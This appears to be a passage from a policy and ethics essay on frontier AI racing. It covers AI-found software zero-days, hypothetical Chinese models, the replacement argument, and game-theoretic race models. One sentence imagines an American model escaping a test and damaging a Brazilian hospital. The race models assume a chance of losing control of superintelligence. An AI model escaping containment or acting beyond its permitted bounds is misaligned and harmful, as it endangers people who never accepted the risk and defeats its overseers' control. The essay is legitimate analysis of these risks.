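Cary and Del Rosso compare software flaws to raspberries because a stockpile of them soon loses its value unless someone keeps refilling it. Companies usually patch a flaw once they know about it, but flaws that nobody knows about last much longer. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and found that they survived almost seven years on average. In a typical year, outsiders independently discovered only about 6 percent of a given stockpile.

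Those figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. Two laboratories using similar models to search the same code would probably find many of the same flaws, so a secret stockpile would start to lose value when a second laboratory caught up. In April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese agency had been hoarding Firefox flaws since the previous October, it would have lost many of them that month.

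In the hypothetical, China would have had sole access to the model for about six months, and its victims would have remained exposed after that until they installed patches. Patching can take years for factories, utilities and old office equipment.

Intruders can also keep their access after the flaw they used is patched, because they may have stolen passwords or created hidden accounts. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a war. Six months of easy entry could therefore have given China access that lasted well after the Americans had a better model.

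### Secret, open or second

How much of this would have happened depends on whether the Chinese model was secret, open or late.

| | China first, in secret | China first, with open weights | China second by a few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can China build a stockpile of unknown flaws? | Yes, until another developer catches up | Only briefly, since everyone can search | Yes, but defenders have already fixed many |
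| Do defenders know they must hurry? | No | Yes, but they get no head start | Yes, and some get a head start |
| Can criminals use the model? | Only if it leaks | At once | Once the developer publishes the weights |
| Who is most exposed? | Targets chosen by the Chinese state | Anyone slow to patch, including in China | Countries and companies without early access |

The United States would be in the most danger if China kept the model secret, but secrecy would also limit how much China could do. Each attack would risk exposing the flaw it exploited, and a wave of unusually skilful attacks would suggest that someone had a new tool. An agency that wanted to keep the secret would therefore have to choose its targets carefully. It could do great damage to a few networks or moderate damage to many, but probably not great damage to many before anyone noticed.

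If a Chinese laboratory had published the weights first, the Chinese state would have gained little advantage over anyone else. Criminals everywhere would have had the model on the same day as software makers. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor security and might be hit early. This disaster would have been different from the one in Anthropic's sentence, with victims on both sides and no clear strategic winner.

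A Chinese model that arrives second can still do harm, though to different targets than if it had arrived first. In one ChinaTalk scenario, the Chinese state gets a secret model after American defenders have spent months with Mythos, and turns it on less prepared countries. It uses stolen citizen records to blackmail Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan, and European suppliers of chipmaking equipment report far more attacks. The scenario's reasoning is sound, because an American head start protects the organisations that use it to repair their systems, and an attacker can target others instead.

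In the three versions, some harms depend on who builds the model first, and others only on who has it. Only the first country can collect flaws while nobody else knows how easy they have become to find. The first developer also decides who gets a warning. A government in second place can still read its citizens' messages, attack networks that are never patched and write exploits for flaws that others have disclosed. Criminals can do the last two as soon as they have the weights. An American lead would delay these harms but not prevent them.

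ChinaTalk's four writers disagreed about which path China would take once it had such a model. Three put the chance of a secret state model at between 10 and 20 percent, partly because private companies had made better progress than the state could expect to make itself. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45 percent. She noted that China hid its nuclear weapons programme and whole industrial cities during the Cold War, and that outsiders do not know how many AI chips the country has. She saw the main obstacle to secrecy as the researchers themselves, because China's best AI researchers form a small, well-connected circle and many have worked abroad.

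All four were forecasting a model that came after Mythos Preview. If China had been the first to build a model with this capability, its government would have had more to gain from secrecy, because no one else would have had the capability. But it would also have had less warning that there was anything to hide.

### What happened in 2026

Events since April 2026 test the scenario in which China builds such a model second. The first claim came from the security company Qihoo 360, which said by April that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal, 2026). Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, judged the company's abilities significant but below those of Mythos. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports his view that Qihoo 360's tool was closer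 to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work but does not do all of it alone.

On 24 June 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a tool called Tulongfeng as "China's version of Mythos", but admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), 360 tried to make up the difference by combining models with its own experts' knowledge, databases of past flaws and automated tools. Zhou likened this approach to a professional team, in contrast to the American approach of raising one "genius hacker".

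Reuters could not verify 360's figures. Zhou Hongyi said Microsoft had acknowledged three old flaws in Windows, Office and Excel, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). But Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one Windows flaw that 360 had claimed in April. Either the claim was false or several teams found the same flaw independently. Independent discovery would suggest that a secret stockpile of flaws can lose its value quickly.

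If 360's approach works even moderately well, it would matter less which state built such a model first, because finding flaws would depend less on having the best model. China could have gained part of the same advantage with a weaker one, and keeping a lead in models would protect American networks less than Anthropic suggests.

Headlines also said that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, but the test Sivesind describes compared it with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, not with Mythos. The security company Semgrep tested how well each found one kind of flaw, in which a website lets users see other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and Claude Code scored 32 to 37 percent. The test did not cover exploiting flaws, and GLM-5.2 completed no exploits in the July test by UK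 AISI and CAISI.

Chinese developers continued to catch up, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. In May, Amodei had warned that defenders had perhaps six to 12 months before comparable attack skills became widely available, and it took about six.

Some harm followed the spread of these skills. Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026) reports that in May, Google's threat analysts confirmed the first known case of an AI system finding a zero-day and building an exploit that was used in a real attack. The attacker, a criminal, used a frontier model to get around two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were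 not very good, because few attackers had the skill to use the models on a large scale.

None of these accounts traces a major attack on American infrastructure to a Chinese model. That is mildly reassuring about open or late Chinese models, at least over a few months. It is much less reassuring about a secret model that came first, because the Chinese models appeared after American companies had repaired thousands of flaws and everyone knew what to watch for. Spying operations are also designed to leave no trace, and Volt Typhoon went unnoticed for years. If Chinese intelligence had used a private model carefully in 2026, the public record might look the same.

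### How it looked from China

People in China are already in this position, since a rival had the model first and refused to share it. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun."

The first reactions in the Chinese technology press were more respectful than hostile. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated several of them. An opinion piece in GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, and a security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought it made sense to let large companies strengthen their defences first. Founder Park suspected a commercial motive, and imagined Anthropic announcing that evil nations would soon have the same weapon and then selling protection to companies that shared its values.

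China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the most careful case for alarm. They argued that Mythos had found serious flaws in systems that Chinese finance, energy and government rely on. Anthropic's partners would get the details and fix their systems, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws on their own and so would stay exposed for longer.

The argument is only partly right. Chinese users can install Linux and Windows patches too, so much of the repair work done by Anthropic's partners also protects China. Chinese companies are still worse off until a patch comes out, and they get no such help with software made and used mainly in China, which Anthropic's partners have little reason to repair. Zhou Hongyi called this imbalance "one-way transparency".

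Chinese officials were still worried in August. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. They were preparing sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first. The same five steps apply to their fear, and they cannot check the third. Anthropic says the model is for defence, but they have no way to verify what American intelligence agencies do with it. Washington would have the same problem if China had built such a model first.

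The Chinese reaction also shows that being second does harm even without an attack. Being second gave 360 an argument for building a similar weapon quickly. Zhou Hongyi said that China could not wait for its models to catch up before it started looking for flaws. He had held similar views for years, and the Atlantic Council records that he called software flaws a national strategic resource in 2017. Mythos gave others a much stronger reason to agree with him.

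### From a lead to domination

Bauschard objects that Amodei does not fully support his step from a Chinese lead in AI to Chinese military domination, which would count as an incomplete chain of links in competitive debating. Amodei's example is AI-driven drones, which require factories as well as a better model. Bauschard asks whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the country can use it at scale.

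He agrees that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect, counter or recover from the attacks. The advantage would be serious because of that specific gap in capability, not because of China's place on a general ranking.

The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that the Mythos hypothetical comes close to that case and requires much less than domination. A state could use such a model against real networks within weeks, because software requires no new factories. China might lose its lead with the next American release, but it would still have hidden access to those networks. In a crisis over Taiwan, it could use that access to cut power or delay shipping for a few days, which might be enough to slow an American response or make a president hesitate.

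The reply works for hacking, where the steps from model to harm are short and mostly well evidenced. It does not apply to drones or to a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. It also does not settle how much of the danger comes from losing the lead and how much from weak defences, because a utility that patches quickly and searches its networks for intruders is safer whoever builds the model first. But in October 2025 a utility would have had no special reason to hurry. Anthropic gave software makers a reason in April 2026 by announcing what its model could do, whereas a Chinese intelligence agency that alone had such a model would have had strong reason to keep quiet.

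## The argument that someone worse will build it anyway

A secret Chinese model could do serious harm, but that gives an American developer a reason to build its own only if holding back would not reduce the danger. According to the replacement argument, it would not, because someone less scrupulous will act instead. This is the first premise of the argument from rivalry, and philosophers were debating it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

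### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, part of a 1973 book, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. He is in poor health, and because his wife has to work, their small children are suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

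Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare. They would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, objecting that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, calls the doctrine he was attacking "negative responsibility". Under it, George would be to blame for the other chemist's extra zeal if he could have prevented it by taking the job.

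An AI company has a weaker excuse than George, the chemist in Williams's example. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George would keep the other chemist out by taking the job, whereas a new AI company usually joins its competitors without replacing any of them. Williams also thought that George's choice would set no significant precedent, since George was not in the public eye and other chemists had probably made up their minds already. But when the head of a leading AI company says that building is the responsible choice, investors, engineers and foreign governments hear it.

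### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is more sympathetic to the utilitarian answer. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that taking the weapons job would not be wrong if it really made nothing worse. But he also sees that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since someone else will always be willing to do their work. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from either of them.

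Glover responds by looking for consequences that the excuse overlooks. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which whoever takes the job instead might never have done. Refusing on principle can also make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues. A scientist who accepts can still campaign against such research, but will look like a hypocrite. One who accepts and secretly works slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

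These side effects do not always settle the matter. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which is close to George's situation, might do less harm by accepting the job. The heads of AI companies are famous and have plenty of other options, so the side effects of their refusing should count for more.

Glover does not think it helps to answer this excuse, as some people do, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If we describe the act fully, as taking a job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take, we get the same answer as when we ask about one person. If we leave out how others will behave, we may get terrible advice. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one. Similarly, nobody would face the dangers of frontier AI if nobody built it,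 but that does not settle what a single developer should do while others are building it.

### If we don't sell it, someone else will

Governments use the replacement argument to defend arms sales. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, said the police could have bought the gas from many other sources and called its origin "a rather immaterial point". The philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and notes that people had used it earlier to defend arms sales to South Africa under apartheid.

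Christensen thinks a seller should start by presuming that a sale will make a difference, because buyers normally choose a supplier whose weapons are better or cheaper. To overcome that presumption, the seller has to know what other suppliers can deliver, when and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. Even if another supplier offers identical weapons, a seller who charges less leaves an oppressive government with money to buy more of them. A seller who looked into none of this and later learns that the sale made no difference was just lucky.

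The same presumption should apply to AI. A developer that tells customers its model can do things no other model can do cannot also tell critics that the model is replaceable. Both claims can be true only if the model is unique now and a rival will match it later, say in six months. In that case the developer has made a difference by bringing the capability forward six months.

American officials have used the argument too. When members of Congress voted in 2019 to halt weapons deliveries to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the Trump administration replied that someone else would supply the weapons, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) checked the claim against two countries that had lost access to some American weapons.

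Pakistan turned to China, but during the Cold War China mostly supplied small arms and less advanced equipment, and Pakistan kept making concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s flying. Turkey bought an air defence system from Russia, lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme as a result, and then held off activating the Russian system for fear of losing more Western aircraft. When the United States restricted sales to Turkey, other NATO members often did the same, which left Turkey with fewer alternatives. However, an American embargo in the 1970s pushed Turkey to build up its own arms industry, and the imported share of its military equipment eventually fell from 70 to 30 percent.

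Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a replacement can be late, inferior or expensive. How well this applies to AI depends on what the developer withholds. Anyone who loses access to an ordinary closed model can download an open-weight one the same day, without needing pilots or spare parts. A new frontier capability is more like an advanced fighter, because few organisations can produce it and they need scarce equipment.

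### The comparison in numbers

A little algebra shows what the replacement argument has to establish. If a careful developer builds a model first, the total harm has three parts:

- *h*, the harm from its own model
- *a*, the harm from speeding up everyone else
- *r*, the harm from the model that a rival builds later

If the developer abstains, the expected harm is *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance that the rival builds the model anyway and *H* is the harm if the rival is first. Building is less harmful when *h* + *a* + *r* is smaller than *q* × *H*.

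Suppose that *h* = 3, *a* = 1, *r* = 3 and *H* = 10. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The expected harm from building is then 7. If the rival is 90 percent likely to build the model anyway, the expected harm from abstaining is 9, so the developer should build. If the rival is only 60 percent likely to build it, the expected harm from abstaining is 6, and the developer should hold back. The answer changes at *q* = 0.7. Someone who uses the argument therefore has to show that replacement is likely enough, given the harms on each side, not just that it is possible.

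This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei considers enormous, but they make little difference to the choice if the rival's model would bring much the same benefits a few months later. The comparison also counts *r* in full, as though the rival were certain to follow. If the rival is only 60 percent likely to build a model whether or not the developer goes first, the harm from building falls to 3 + 1 + 1.8 = 5.8, slightly below the 6 for abstaining. But if going first raises the rival's chance of building to 90 percent, the harm from building is 6.7, and abstaining is better again. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the developer's choice affects what the rival does.

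### What the rival would have done

Mateusz notes that people who want the United States to race usually say that China would race anyway. He answers that an American project to gain a decisive advantage might provoke the Chinese project its supporters fear. There is some evidence that American advances provoke Chinese ones, as when DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 and Zhou Hongyi called for a Chinese Mythos.

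How fast China is catching up is therefore a poor measure of *q*. We have only observed Chinese progress while American companies kept building, showed what was possible and sold access to models that others could distil. Without the American models, the Chinese ones would probably have arrived later, though they might still have arrived, since some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI themselves.

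The value of *q* also depends on the deadline. Someone will probably build almost any useful technology eventually, so "someone will build it anyway" is easy to believe when nobody gives a date. A rival might have a 30 percent chance of building a certain model within a year and a 95 percent chance within ten. A developer that abstains could then give defenders and governments years to prepare, even if the rival eventually succeeds.

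The argument also depends on who the replacement would be. If Anthropic alone had held back, the next company to build a model like Mythos Preview would probably have been American, since the best Chinese models were several months behind. Suppose that company were nearly as careful as Anthropic, so that *H* was 6.5 instead of 10. Even if replacement were certain, the expected harm from abstaining would then be 6.5, still less than the 7 from building. Rivalry with China is thus a much better reason for the American industry as a whole to keep building than for any one company to do so. A company could argue that its American competitors are reckless, but that argument doesn't depend on rivalry with China.

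The rival can still build its model later, so being first helps only if that model does less harm when it comes second, with *r* well below *H*. Mythos Preview probably had this effect in cybersecurity, because software makers repaired thousands of flaws before Chinese developers caught up. For dangers that nobody can patch, such as mass surveillance, *r* may be almost as large as *H*. If *r* is 5 instead of 3, building and abstaining each lead to an expected harm of 9 at *q* = 0.9.

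The harm from speeding everyone up is easy to overlook because each developer causes only a small part of it. Glover illustrates this kind of mistake with a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that each person is responsible for a share of the total harm, however small. If ten companies each bring a dangerous capability forward by a month, none can dismiss its month as negligible.

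### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, hoping to build AI more carefully. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a safety grade no better than DeepSeek's.

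The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worried about what other AI developers would do, and they responded by starting new ones. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the view that people concerned about AI safety played a substantial part in founding these companies, and so made advanced AI arrive sooner. It is hard to say how much sooner, because Google had the researchers and computers to go on without any of its new competitors. But the history does show that a developer's sincere belief that it is the most careful is weak evidence that it is, because several developers can believe this and at most one can be right.

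The mistakes are also likely to favour building. Among developers with similar plans, the one that most underestimates the harm from its own model will be the most willing to build. In the example, a developer that believes *h* is 3 will build at *q* = 0.9. If *h* is really 6, building leads to a harm of 10 and abstaining to a harm of 9.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, is unusually open about how uncertain these judgements are in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He imagined the AI industry with and without the company and felt worse about the version without it. He thought the useful things Anthropic was well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, outweighed its contribution to the race, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also worried that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues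 could distort his views, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. A company cannot easily take that precaution, because it would lose most of its value if it decided to stop building.

One way to test whether a developer is sincere in making this argument is to ask what it would do if the rival dropped out. Christensen distinguishes between sellers who would supply an oppressive government regardless and those who do so only when they expect the sale to make no difference. Joseph Rotblat passed this kind of test when he left the atomic bomb project. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, hopes he would have done the same but admits he does not know. A developer could make its claim more credible by saying in advance what evidence about China would lead it to stop.

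In November 2026 Amodei gave a different condition, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He evidently does not rely on the replacement argument alone, since that argument by itself could require a developer to build even a very dangerous model as long as the rival's would be worse.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main reply to critics is that a careful company changes how other companies behave. He says he helped found Anthropic on the theory that it could lower the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

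Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies whose offers they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

If he is right, building reduces *r*. Suppose that a good example cuts *r* from 3 to 1.5. At *q* = 0.6, building then costs 5.5 and abstaining costs 6, so the careful developer should build. But Amodei admits a "real tension", because the race to the top works best for the leading company and being ahead also speeds up the field. If leading raises *a* from 1 to 2, building costs 6.5, and abstaining is better again. He adds that a company can still have some influence without leading, which would let it speed up the field less.

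Amodei's mechanism should work much better on American companies than on Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic for the same engineers and customers. Few people choose between job offers from Anthropic and Zhipu, and Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Chinese developers can still imitate what they see. 360 copied the structure of Project Glasswing, and Zhipu gave selected partners early access to GLM-5.3. But Mythos Preview encouraged haste as well as caution, since 360 was also trying to match its abilities.

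The best evidence for a race to the top would be a burdensome safety practice that one company introduced and competitors adopted before any government asked for it, then kept when it became inconvenient. Safety frameworks come close. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 AI summit, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. More recently, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the industry. The evidence would be stronger if competitors gave evaluators the same access and let them publish unwelcome findings.

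Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes the replacement argument part of a safety policy. Anthropic also dropped its pledge not to train a system without guaranteed safety measures. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That would show that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but not that other developers follow its example.

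### Objections that do not depend on outcomes

Even if building leads to less harm overall, it might still be wrong. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. Christensen describes a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a visitor some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it still seems wrong for the visitor to kill him for jellybeans.

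AI developers do not intend their models to hurt anyone, so they are more like an arms seller who foresees harm without wanting it than like the visitor. Christensen thinks that such a seller may still be exploiting the victims, by profiting from others' readiness to arm their oppressors. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by relieving it. A developer can claim to resemble the funeral director if its work makes AI less dangerous for everyone, but the claim is weaker if it merely expects to be slightly less harmful than its rivals while earning billions.

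Williams's integrity objection is that people should not have to abandon their deepest commitments whenever someone else threatens to do worse. Glover calls a related idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks it can become self-indulgent, because others may suffer so that they can keep their hands clean. He retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman whose angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

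Glover's criticism is strongest when refusing will certainly lead to deaths. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas an AI developer only guesses at *q*. An engineer who declines to build a dangerous model, even though a rival might do something worse, is not clearly sacrificing other people's lives to keep a clean conscience.

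Jim's case also differs from AI development because the villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept it. Christensen points out that many philosophers who would let Jim shoot one of the twenty would not let him shoot someone from a neighbouring village, whom the soldiers did not plan to kill. Similarly, an American model that escaped from a test and damaged a hospital in Brazil might harm patients whom a Chinese model would never have threatened, and who were never asked to accept the risk.

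*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from a research centre at Stanford University, argued that people should be able to refuse to let AI models use their data or make decisions about them. Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe, so the people at risk are entitled to ask, as Grace does, whether hurrying is a good strategy.

This objection cannot mean that every risk needs everyone's consent, since that would rule out cars and power stations. Societies usually let elected governments limit such risks, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI development. Such a law would give Americans some say over the risks that developers take, but people in other countries would face many of the same risks without a vote.

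## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

Each developer decides partly by guessing what its rival will do, whereas the replacement argument treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability. This guessing can make two developers careless when both would rather be careful. Suppose two laboratories would each like to spend six months testing a new model. If only one of them tests, the other launches first and takes the customers, or the military benefit if the two are in rival countries. Both may therefore skip the tests and release untested models, and neither gains a lead.

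### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but loses by cooperating alone. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could catch a rabbit alone.

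*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that an AI race can be either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. In its model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The first to finish either controls its system and wins, or loses control of it, which is a catastrophe for both.

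Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to the rival is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to each side. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, and A's payoff is listed first.

| 5% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

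| 20% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

At 5 percent, A should build whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −4.5 by building and −14 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up worse off than if both had held back. At 20 percent, A should build only if it expects B to build.

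The two games require different policies. At 5 percent, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs inspectors and penalties. A penalty above 5 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and one above 9.5 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. At 20 percent, neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so inspectors only need to reassure each side that the other is complying. Each should hold back if it is at least 45 percent sure that the other will.

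If winning has value *W* and a catastrophe does harm *D*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent here, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. It would be 1 percent if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if *W* and *D* were equal. One reader of the post objected that leaders might value winning very highly if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

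Agreement is still hard just beyond the threshold. At 12 percent, each side has to be about 82 percent sure that the other will cooperate. How bad losing would be does not change which game the two sides are playing, as the post correctly notes, but it does change how much reassurance they need. If the loss were 40 instead of 10, the 20 percent case would still be a stag hunt, but each side would have to be 67 percent sure. Fear of China therefore makes an agreement harder to reach even when it does not make one impossible.

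The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If American leaders estimate the risk at 20 percent and Chinese leaders at 5 percent, China would want to build even if it fully trusted the United States. Shared evidence of the danger would then help the two reach an agreement more than extra inspections would.

### Racing to the Precipice

Developers also choose how careful to be, which a choice between building and holding back leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice. Their model has five parts:

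- **Capability.** Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Who wins.** The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

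A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If *µ* is 10, this rarely changes the winner, but if *µ* is 0.5, recklessness matters more than skill. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the outcome depends on what they know.

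If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises that chance by half a percentage point, but it also adds a one percent risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety, A wins, and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half that capability. A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.55. A still wins, by 0.7 to 0.55, but the risk of disaster is now 30 percent.

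If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could score 1.1 by dropping every precaution. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score only 0.9. B could beat that with a safety level of 0.1, and would prefer a 10 percent chance of success to letting A win. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, which raises the risk of disaster to 70 percent.

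Knowing a rival's position can also make the leader more careful. If A's capability were 1.8 and B's only 0.4, A would know it could take every precaution and still win, so there would be no risk. If A knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run a 10 percent risk. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

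Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might draw gives these risks of disaster:

| *µ* | *e* | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these cases, reducing enmity always lowers the risk, as does making skill more important than risk-taking. Teams are safest in every row when they know nothing about capabilities, but in the last row, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises it to 60 percent without information and to about 67 percent whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

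A team that knows what staff and computers it has might still not know its own capability if it doesn't know how hard the problem is. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research. It describes 2026 less well, when government testers publish how many months separate American and Chinese models. If their model of competition is right, figures showing that the two countries are close could encourage both to take risks.

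The public information in the model concerns capability, so its result is no reason to keep safety measures secret. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, which inspectors could make easier to reach by checking each side's precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they suggest joint projects and shared goals as ways to reduce enmity.

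### Luck, hostility and the frustrated follower

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the most capable team always wins unless it chooses to be much more careful than its rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*)), where *g* is its lead in performance after subtracting safety and *m* is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent if *m* is 6. A decisive race here is one in which small leads reliably produce victory, whereas Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" implies that the victory lasts.

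States have less reason to cut safety when luck matters more, because they gain less by doing so. Luck also changes the effect of information. In the example the three researchers plot, public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Publishing the gap between American and Chinese models might therefore reduce the danger if researchers cannot predict which approach will work, and increase it if everyone knows that more chips will bring success.

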